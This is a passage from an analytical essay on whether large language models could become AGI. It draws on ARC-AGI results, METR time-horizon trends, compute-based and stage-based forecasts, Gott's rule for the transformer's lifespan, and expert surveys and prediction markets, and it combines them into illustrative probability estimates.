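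The ARC-AGI tests try to limit how much test-takers can rely on prior knowledge and practice. Their puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, and the official scores come from puzzles that the organizers keep off the public internet. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a rule, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games instead.

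The statement that humans solve 100% of the puzzles can mislead, because a typical person would score lower. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, and the organizers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved.

| Test | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Above 90% |
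| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 (release) | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra got both September scores, but only the Provider Adapter let it keep its reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that harness also condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window, while the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write.

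Astra's score depended more on whether its reasoning was retained than on how much reasoning it did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, about 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warned against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations greatly raised that model's scores too.

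These scores are also a rare measurement of how well notes replace memory. Astra kept good notes, with compact entries for its position, the rules and the next moves, but it still got less than two-thirds of the way on the Standard harness.

On the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. Of the test's measures, it is the closest to Chollet's definition.

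But it counts only the experience a player gains inside the game. Chollet's formula also divides by what the player already knew, and Astra had trained on a vast amount of text and many practice tasks. Counting all of that training would make Astra look far less efficient. A human tester also brings decades of experience and the results of evolution, though, and nobody has a good way to measure that background and Astra's training on the same scale.

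Chollet has long argued that AI should search for short programs that explain what it sees, instead of relying only on learned patterns. Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run code. It wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and moving guards, and then checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize (2026) had already given a mid-year award to a small open LLM that played by writing and running Python.

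Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without any neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent per task. The program did better when combined with a neural system. Chollet may therefore be right about programs but wrong that LLMs were a detour, if LLMs are good at writing the programs.

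Chollet's best-known verdict on LLMs, that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", is out of date. He said it on a podcast in 2024, and Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted it in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. In an analysis that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress toward generalization, though not AGI. Newer models can't noticeably improve on the 99.9% score, so further gains on ARC-AGI-3 would have to come on the Standard harness. ARC Prize is considering testing open-ended innovation and self-improving AI next.

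### Harness, training or architecture

We can sort these gaps by what would have to change to close them. A gap comes from the harness if the same weights do better with different software, and from the training if the same network does better after different training. If neither change closes a gap, that is evidence that AGI needs a new architecture.

By this test, Astra's remaining trouble with ARC-AGI-3 came mostly from its harness. Finding new mathematics seems to take the right training, a proof checker and a large budget. It is unknown whether the same combination can produce new ideas in history or business strategy, because there the developer has no easy way to tell a good idea from a bad one.

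Lasting learning may require a modest change to an LLM's architecture. Lin and colleagues' method depends on a special memory layer and a new rule for updating it. But their model still learned mainly by predicting human text, so it would count as an LLM under the definition suggested earlier. If something like it works in large models, Sutton's objection will have been a good argument against the scaling claim but not against the possibility claim.

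The strongest case for a new design is data efficiency. A harness can't reduce the amount of text that pretraining takes, and the brain proves that a more efficient learner can exist. A developer can still reach AGI with an inefficient learner if it can buy or generate enough data, as it can for code and mathematics. It can't yet get enough data on robots' movements, or on hospital managers' decisions and their results. A design that learned from a few hundred examples would have its biggest advantage in areas like these.

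## What progress trends say about continuity with current systems

Nobody knows when someone will build such a learner, or whether LLMs can reach AGI without one. Many forecasters therefore leave the mechanism aside and extrapolate from past progress. They fit a curve to some measure of ability over time and extend it to a level they take to mean AGI.

Forecasting AGI by extending a trend to a chosen level assumes that whatever drove past gains will keep growing at a similar rate, and that the measure tracks the ability people care about. Forecasters can check both assumptions as new data comes in. They also assume that the chosen level amounts to AGI, which is mostly a judgment.

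### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task, in a harness with tools, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

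P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length t at which the probability of success is one half, and β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a two-hour horizon usually works for less than two hours, since models typically finish tasks several times faster than people. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, and always failed on another third. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, so someone who already knew the project would be faster.

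| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
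| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its older results on a larger set of tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%.

When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the larger task set, the doubling time is 196 days for the same long trend, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The old task set gives 109 days for models since 2024, so part of that speed depends on which tasks METR uses.

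METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, the results can show that its time horizon is long but can't measure it precisely.

### Projecting to a month of work

A 2,000-hour working year has about 167 hours a month. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, which is close to the rate since 2023, the wait until it reaches 167 hours is:

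4 × log₂(167/16) ≈ 4 × 3.4 ≈ 14 months

Counting from March 2026, a model would reach a one-month horizon around May 2027. Changing one input at a time gives other dates.

| Change to the projection | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | May 2027 |
| Horizon doubles every 89 days | 10 | January 2027 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days | 22 | January 2028 |
| True starting horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 18 | September 2027 |
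| 80% success, starting from 4 hours | 22 | January 2028 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalyzed METR's data to include uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by that factor, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Exponential growth quickly makes up for a wrong starting value, so an error in the growth rate affects forecasts much more, especially over long periods.

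The same growth rate may also reflect different amounts of improvement at different points on the trend line. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, and that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through the easier range mostly in 2024, so the very fast doubling since then probably overstates how quickly they were improving.

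Companies can also slow down on purpose, as OpenAI did when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. But AI systems that help with AI research could shorten the doubling time. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges.

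### Does the line describe real work?

A program can score METR's tasks, the tasks involve no other people, and mistakes along the way rarely do much harm. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that these conditions, together with a small and unrepresentative group of human testers, make the results nearly useless for predicting effects on real jobs. That seems too strong, because the exponential growth seems to carry over to other domains better than the length of the horizons does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar growth, though the horizons differed widely.

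OpenAI has published how often its agents complete research tasks set by its own staff. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT, reports that success rose from 23% in March to 46% in the autumn on tasks worth two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore still failed to complete more than half of the tasks in each group.

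Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used the same data to argue that the forecasts are badly inflated. He estimated that the time horizon on real tasks, at an 80% success rate, was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

A rough logistic curve through OpenAI's four percentages suggests how rapid progress and Naam's short horizons can both be real. It puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours by October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. On this reading, the agents got much better at long tasks but still failed a fair share of short ones. Two bands of tasks are too few to fit a curve reliably, though, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over.

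Judgment is another weak point. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, with results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models kept improving on tasks that a program can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this kind of task too, and METR now rates some of them "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

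Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six leading models on its own office work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Reaching a one-month horizon on METR's tasks therefore wouldn't be enough to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, let alone Hassabis's.

### The models changed while the line stayed straight

The earliest models on METR's chart, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, had no post-training. Later ones did, and in 2024 developers used reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning model on the chart was o1 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Later models also use tools for hours at a time. METR's 2025 paper attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and recovery from mistakes, along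 with better reasoning and tool use.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks, making them answer immediately, without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 could handle questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled only about once a year since 2019. Over seven years, yearly doubling multiplies a horizon by 128, while METR's doubling time of 196 days multiplies it by over 8,000. The comparison is loose because the two sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that a large part of METR's trend came from things developers added to the original recipe.

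METR's trend line is therefore evidence that current research will keep making progress, but much weaker evidence that the architecture will stay the same. METR tests the leading models regardless of their architecture, so if a lab replaced the transformer next year, METR could plot the new system on the same chart. The trend could continue in a straight line up to AGI even if the path claim were false.

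The trend gives weaker support to the scaling claim. Supporters can't cite the whole trend, because it includes reasoning models, which most people would say were a new idea. If reinforcement learning now counts as a current method that needs no successor, then current methods alone have sustained the trend for only about two years.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on computing power instead of test results. She used reference points from biology to estimate how much computation it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

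A brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so learning what a person learns by that age would take about 10²⁴ operations. Rerunning evolution might take about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these two. For those, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and used machine-learning experiments to guess how much training it would need. She then estimated when someone could afford the computation, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

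Cotra modeled new ideas as a smooth decline in the computation required, which halved every two or three years as algorithms improved. She also gave a 10% chance that more computation would be needed than any of her reference points implied. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that AGI would come from methods nobody had yet invented, whose computing needs couldn't be estimated from the methods of 2020. Cotra's lowest reference point, the lifetime figure, now looks too low. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty times that figure, yet few people consider GPT-4 transformative in her sense.

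### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts AI progress in stages. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team estimates how much "effective compute" this requires and when a lab will have it. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

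It now sets that requirement in three ways. The first extends the trend in METR's time horizon, though nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. The second extends the trend in company revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The third, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

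The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated in mid-2026 that uplift was 2 and that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then:

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 5 × 4.2 ≈ 21 months

This puts the median arrival date for an Automated Coder in the first half of 2028. That estimate depends on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. If uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait would be about 44 months.

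Kokotajlo found that the three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the methods share many assumptions and rely on the same forecaster's guesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods would be. His colleague Brendan Halstead puts the probability of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so his median also falls before 2030. He reached these figures by lowering the model's, which he thought were too confident. AGI, which the team defines as an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would come later. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

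This model does not treat a new architecture as a separate variable. It would count one as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, and automated researchers could bring such gains sooner. Eli Lifland, another member, moves his dates later to allow for limitations that the model leaves out, and the need for a breakthrough would naturally be one of them. So a median of 2028 could be right whether the Automated Coder is a larger Claude or something with a different design, and the model doesn't assign a probability to either.

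### Reasons to expect a break

AI has changed methods abruptly before. In the ImageNet competition, the best programs mislabeled about 28% of photographs in 2010 and 26% in 2011. A deep neural network cut the figure to 16% in 2012, and within a few years nearly every entrant had switched to deep networks. A forecast that extended the 2010–2011 trend would have missed both the sudden improvement and the change of method. The history of symbolic AI, as Hooker recounts it, is an example of a slower change of method.

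Byrnes, who expects brain-like AGI, forecasts that LLMs will level off first. He thinks they depend on knowledge people have already worked out and can't keep building new understanding of their own. In *Foom & Doom* he also argued that very little research would separate a brain-like system that looks unimpressive from a superintelligent one. If he is right, METR's chart would give hardly any warning of AGI, because the brain-like system would barely appear on it beforehand. METR's data could still reveal the LLM plateau. It shows none so far, although an 80% horizon on real work that hardly moves is what one would expect early in a plateau.

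Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027 because scaling up reinforcement learning costs more as it takes a larger share of the training budget. Using ten times as much raises the total budget by 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it, but by 450% if it starts at half. This would explain why horizons have recently grown faster than their long-run rate, and it would make the 22-month projection better than the 14-month one. Developers might avoid this slowdown by finding another ingredient that is still cheap to scale up, as they did in 2024, but that would be a new idea of the kind the scaling claim rules out.

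In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard, arguing that nobody would hire an accountant who got half the accounts right. Ord has suggested converting between standards by assuming that a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Under that assumption, a 16-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 5 hours at 80%, close to the 4 hours on METR's chart, and only 14 minutes at 99%. Getting from 14 minutes to a working month at 99% takes 9.5 doublings, or a little over three years at four months each. Requiring higher reliability therefore makes the forecast date considerably later, but models would still reach a working month if reliability keeps improving at the same pace. OpenAI's data on real tasks is a reason to doubt that it will.

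Marcus also thinks that much of the recent progress came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check outputs, and that this vindicates neurosymbolic systems. He may be right about the cause, but a system in which an LLM decides when to run the code is still LLM-based under the definition suggested earlier. His argument therefore challenges pure scaling but does not challenge the path claim.

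### How earlier predictions turned out

Predictions of specific limits on LLMs have a poor record. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models answered such questions correctly within about a year. Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He maintains that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling, and he has a case on that narrower point. Late in 2024, news reports described shrinking gains from larger pretraining runs. That method may have reached a real limit, but labs kept the trend going by turning to reasoning models. Models also reached high scores on the ARC-AGI tests, which were designed to resist LLMs, sooner than almost anyone expected.

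Even forecasters who rely on trends have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and her forecast already looked much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

Other forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding reasonably good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was then little more than two hours, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

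An older case is more worrying for anyone who extrapolates to AGI. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that supercomputers would match the human brain by 2010. Supercomputers reached his estimate of the brain's power on time, but that wasn't enough to produce human-level AI.

Trend-based forecasts of the next year or two have mostly been off by months, while claims that LLMs could never do some particular thing have often been flatly wrong. People remember the most embarrassing forecasts on both sides, so this isn't a fair sample. Neither record is much evidence about AGI itself, because a forecaster can predict a score well and still misjudge what it means.

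### How long might the transformer last?

A cruder forecast uses only the design's age, not the benchmarks. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed this method in 1993. He got the idea when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built, and assumed he had arrived at a random moment in its existence.

Apply this to a design that has lasted T years. If we are observing it at a random moment, the fraction of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will last at least t more years if that fraction is no more than T/(T + t), so:

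P(lasts at least t more years) = T / (T + t)

The transformer dates from June 2017, so it is 9.5 years old, and January 2030 is about 3.1 years away. The rule gives about a 75% chance (9.5/12.6) that the transformer will still be the leading design then.

That number is not very reliable, because it depends on what we count as having lasted. The same rule gives 82% for deep networks, which have led the field since 2012, but only 42% for reasoning models, which date from September 2024. By a strict definition, the transformer's dominance may already be ending, since hybrids such as Qwen3.5 replace most of its attention layers.

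Gott's rule also gives every year equal weight. Far more people and money now go into AI research than in 2017, and AI systems do some of the work. If the next three years contain three times as much research per year as the past average, they count as about 9.3 ordinary years, and the probability drops to 51%. But the transformer's hardware advantage and head start make it harder to displace. The rule leaves out all of this information, so it is useful mainly when no better evidence is available.

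It does show one thing that survives doubts about the exact numbers, which is how much depends on when AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives in January | Chance that the transformer still leads |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 90% |
| 2030 | 75% |
| 2035 | 54% |
| 2040 | 42% |

Someone who expects AGI in 2028 should be fairly confident that it will resemble today's models, because a different design would have to be invented, funded and trained in about a year. There is much less reason for confidence for someone who expects it in 2040. A slowdown of the kind Ord predicts would therefore weaken the path claim even if LLMs could eventually reach AGI, because other designs would have more time to reach it first.

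## What surveys and prediction markets say, and how to combine the estimates

Besides the age of the transformer, a forecaster can consider what AI researchers and prediction market traders expect. Their estimates are about different claims, but people often quote an estimate for one claim as if it settled another.

### The 76% who doubt scaling

The best-known number comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). In that survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, a figure that *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) also reports. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

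This is very nearly the scaling claim, but "current AI approaches" covers LLMs and also image models, game-playing agents and robots that learn by trial and error.

Journalists described the survey question too narrowly. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said it was about "the scaling up of large language models". The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, left out scaling altogether, although the article itself described the question correctly. Fortune (2025) was closer when it used the survey figure to support LeCun's remark about "just scaling up LLMs", which is also about scaling.

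Some respondents may have doubted much more than LLMs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped organize the report, told Live Science that current approaches all involve training "large feedforward circuits". He thinks such circuits represent concepts so clumsily that they become something like giant lookup tables, and that this is why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. His objection applies to systems that aren't LLMs, including those Go programs, so anyone who agrees with him should also doubt that scaling up LeCun's designs would work.

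Among people who answered the survey's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques. This result seems to bear more directly on LLMs, but it's hard to know what 50% means. AlphaProof, for example, combines a neural network with a tree search and a proof checker, and there is no obvious way to calculate what percentage of it is symbolic.

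Respondents could skip topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. If 200 people answered the AGI question, the ordinary sampling error would be about six percentage points either way, too small to overturn the majority. Self-selection is a bigger worry in this survey and others, because people who ignore the invitations might think quite differently. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, invited 99,516 researchers to their survey and got 4,260 usable responses, or about 4%.

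The 76% is also a share of people, which is easy to misread as a 76% chance that scaling will fail. Suppose the doubters gave scaling a 15% chance on average and everyone else gave it 70%. The average across all respondents would be:

0.76 × 0.15 + 0.24 × 0.70 ≈ 0.28

So the same survey result could be consistent with an average probability of failure of 72%, or with a quite different average if the doubters were more or less confident, because "unlikely" can mean 5% to one person and 35% to another.

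The survey answers are also old. In early 2025, Live Science cited GPT-5's absence as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several much stronger models. Although the survey is decent evidence of what one group of mostly academic researchers thought at the time, it is rather weak evidence of how they would answer today.

### Doubting scaling while trusting LLMs

Isaac King's Manifold market on whether an LLM could be AGI rose from 48% in December 2024 to 75% by April 2025. That same spring, three-quarters of respondents to AAAI's survey doubted that scaling would lead to AGI.

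Both figures can be reasonable. Someone could give a 20% chance that scaling current methods is enough for AGI, a 55% chance that LLMs need a new idea but can get there with it, and a 25% chance that no feasible LLM could ever be AGI. This person would answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question but put the probability on King's market at 75%, the sum of the first two chances. The new idea could be something like the memory layer that Jessy Lin and colleagues used to let a model learn new facts.

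Prominent people who doubt scaling include Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has said that after five years of scaling, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", according to Transformer. His remark leaves open whether the research will improve LLMs or replace them.

An older survey is also consistent with the view that LLMs are a big step toward AGI but that more compute alone will fall short. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), which came out a few months before ChatGPT, 57% of the natural language processing researchers surveyed agreed that recent research had advanced us toward AGI in some significant way. The survey deliberately left AGI undefined.

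But the 75% is probably higher than traders' actual confidence in LLMs, because King's rules make it almost impossible for the market to resolve No. Even a trader who thought LLMs were hopeless would have had little reason to bet on No.

### What the other markets measure

Manifold's market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer comes closest to the path claim, and it stood at 44% on February 23, 2026. In November 2025, Manifold's version of Carlini's question about whether the best AI system will still look like an improved Llama stood at 80% for January 2027 and 52% for January 2030.

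On Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, 267 forecasters gave a median answer of 95% to Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, but their mean answer was 84.8%. A gap like this results when most people are nearly certain and a few give much lower answers. For example, if eight people say 95% and two say 45%, the median is 95% and the mean is 85%.

An LLM is a deep network, so nobody should give the path claim a higher probability than they give to AGI being built with deep learning. But that probability is so high that it hardly limits the estimate for the path claim. LeCun's JEPA models and Silver's game-playing agents also use deep learning, so either could be the first AGI and the answer to the deep learning question would still be Yes.

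| Question | What it measures | Answer | Date | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | Scaling claim | 76% of respondents say unlikely or very unlikely | March 2025 | Up to 475 |
| Could an LLM be AGI? | Possibility claim | 75% | April 2025 | – |
| Will the first AGI be a transformer? | Path claim, judged by design | 44% | February 2026 | – |
| Will the best system look like an improved Llama? | How long the design lasts | 80% for 2027, 52% for 2030 | November 2025 | 4 |
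| Will the first AGI use deep learning? | Upper limit on the path claim | 95% (median) | October 2024 | 267 |
| Will AGI come from a company that sells a model over an API? | Who builds AGI | 67% | April 2026 | 88 |

The last row comes from Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling*, which is about companies that let other people's software use their models through an API, or programming interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count. The rules don't restrict how the winner builds its AGI, so the 67% is not an estimate of whether AGI will come from an LLM, even though these companies sell LLMs. The answer would be Yes if Google DeepMind reached AGI with a simulated world and no language model, or if AMI Labs built AGI from a JEPA model after making API access its main business. It would be No if Apple, which the rules list as a company that doesn't count,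 got there first with an ordinary transformer.

The rules are also unclear about which companies count. Traders pointed out that Google's main product is search, and that X, which the rules exclude by name, now has an API for its Grok models.

Forecasters tend to give the transformer a high probability of lasting when the date is near. In Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), 65 forecasters gave 90% for December 2025. A related question about January 2027 stood at 92%, compared with 80% on Carlini's question for the same date. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since Metaculus asked about results on language benchmarks while Carlini asked what the best AI system of any kind would look like.

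### Why the prices can't be subtracted

Subtracting one market's percentage from another's can give a misleading estimate. For example, the API market stood at 67% and the transformer market at 44%, but the 23-point difference isn't necessarily the chance that an API company will build an AGI that isn't a transformer.

That would be wrong even if both markets defined AGI the same way and had ideal traders. The chance that an API company builds an AGI that isn't a transformer would be at least 23%, and exactly 23% only if every transformer AGI came from an API company. If some came from other companies, the chance would be higher. It could be as high as 56%, the entire probability that the first AGI isn't a transformer.

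The markets also define AGI differently. In the API market, it means a single model that can solve "any Human-complete task". One trader searched for that term and found little more than a passing mention on a forum and an old blog post. The transformer market relies on another question to decide when AGI has arrived, and Manifold will cancel the market if there is no AGI by 2049. The API market runs until 2040 and has no such rule, so its 67% could include some traders' doubts about whether AGI will arrive in time. The transformer market's 44% shouldn't include those doubts.

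A market price may reflect the views of only a few people. Manifold's version of Carlini's question stood at 52%, but only four people had traded on it, and it showed just Ṁ72 of the site's play money. Every new user is offered Ṁ1,000, so a single newcomer could probably have moved the price a long way.

Distant deadlines also give traders little reason to correct wrong prices. Suppose a trader is sure that the true chance of a transformer AGI is 60% and can buy shares at 44%. On average, a stake of 44 would return 60, a gain of 36%. If the payout takes 20 years, that is about 1.6% a year, and most people can find a better use for their money, even play money. The trader also has to trust that someone will still be around to judge which component did "the majority of the system's reasoning and planning".

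Surveys of experts avoid some of these problems but have their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that how a survey frames its questions substantially changes the answers, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI because it hasn't happened yet. Experts also disagree widely about narrower questions. In a 2025 survey that the review describes, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous math problem with a $1 million prize) by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

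### An illustrative estimate

The published numbers don't fit together, so a forecaster who wants a probability for the path claim has to choose one definition and build the estimate from consistent parts. One way is to split the estimate by when AGI arrives. The inputs below are illustrative and assume that AGI arrives eventually. They use the middle definition from earlier, in which a system is LLM-based if the component that does most of its reasoning was pretrained mainly by predicting human text.

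| AGI arrives | Probability | Chance it is LLM-based | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.255 |
| In the 2030s | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
| 2040 or later | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.070 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.50 |

The third column falls with time, roughly in line with the earlier estimate of how long the transformer will keep its lead.

This forecaster would be right to give a different number on Manifold, even if "transformer" and "LLM-based" meant the same thing. Suppose half of the probability for 2040 or later falls before 2049, and that an AGI in that period has a 25% chance of being LLM-based. Since the market ignores every future in which AGI takes longer, the forecaster's figure for it would be:

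(0.255 + 0.175 + 0.175 × 0.25) / (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.175) ≈ 0.57

One cancellation rule has moved the answer by seven points without any change in what the forecaster believes.

Splitting by date can also go wrong. *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how LLMs' values influence their answers, includes a model's written reasoning about whether Gary Marcus is mistaken about current AI. The model set out to multiply the probability of AGI before 2035 by the probability that such an AGI would come mainly from scaling LLMs. The product is a valid probability, but it isn't the probability that AGI will come from LLMs whenever it arrives, because it counts every future in which AGI arrives after 2035 against LLMs. With made-up inputs of 45% and 60%, the product is 27%, which could be mistaken for skepticism about LLMs even though the 60% means that an AGI built before 2035 would probably come mainly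 from scaling them.

### How much the date and the definition matter

If our forecaster came to expect AGI sooner and changed the probabilities of the three periods to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, with the third column unchanged, the probability of the path claim would rise from 50% to 68%. With later dates (0.10, 0.30 and 0.60), it would fall to about 36%. Every ten points of probability moved from the last period to the first raise it by 6.5 points.

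The later dates are in line with surveys of AI researchers. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. A similar survey a year earlier gave a median of 2060. O'Donovan and colleagues object to such surveys altogether, arguing that they treat researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and divided those researchers are. The 13-year shift between surveys only a year apart suggests that the exact date is unreliable.

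The definition of "LLM-based" has an even larger effect. If it means recognizable as an improved Llama, plausible values for the three periods might be 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05. If it means only that the system contains an LLM, perhaps to handle conversation with people, the values might be 0.98, 0.90 and 0.75.

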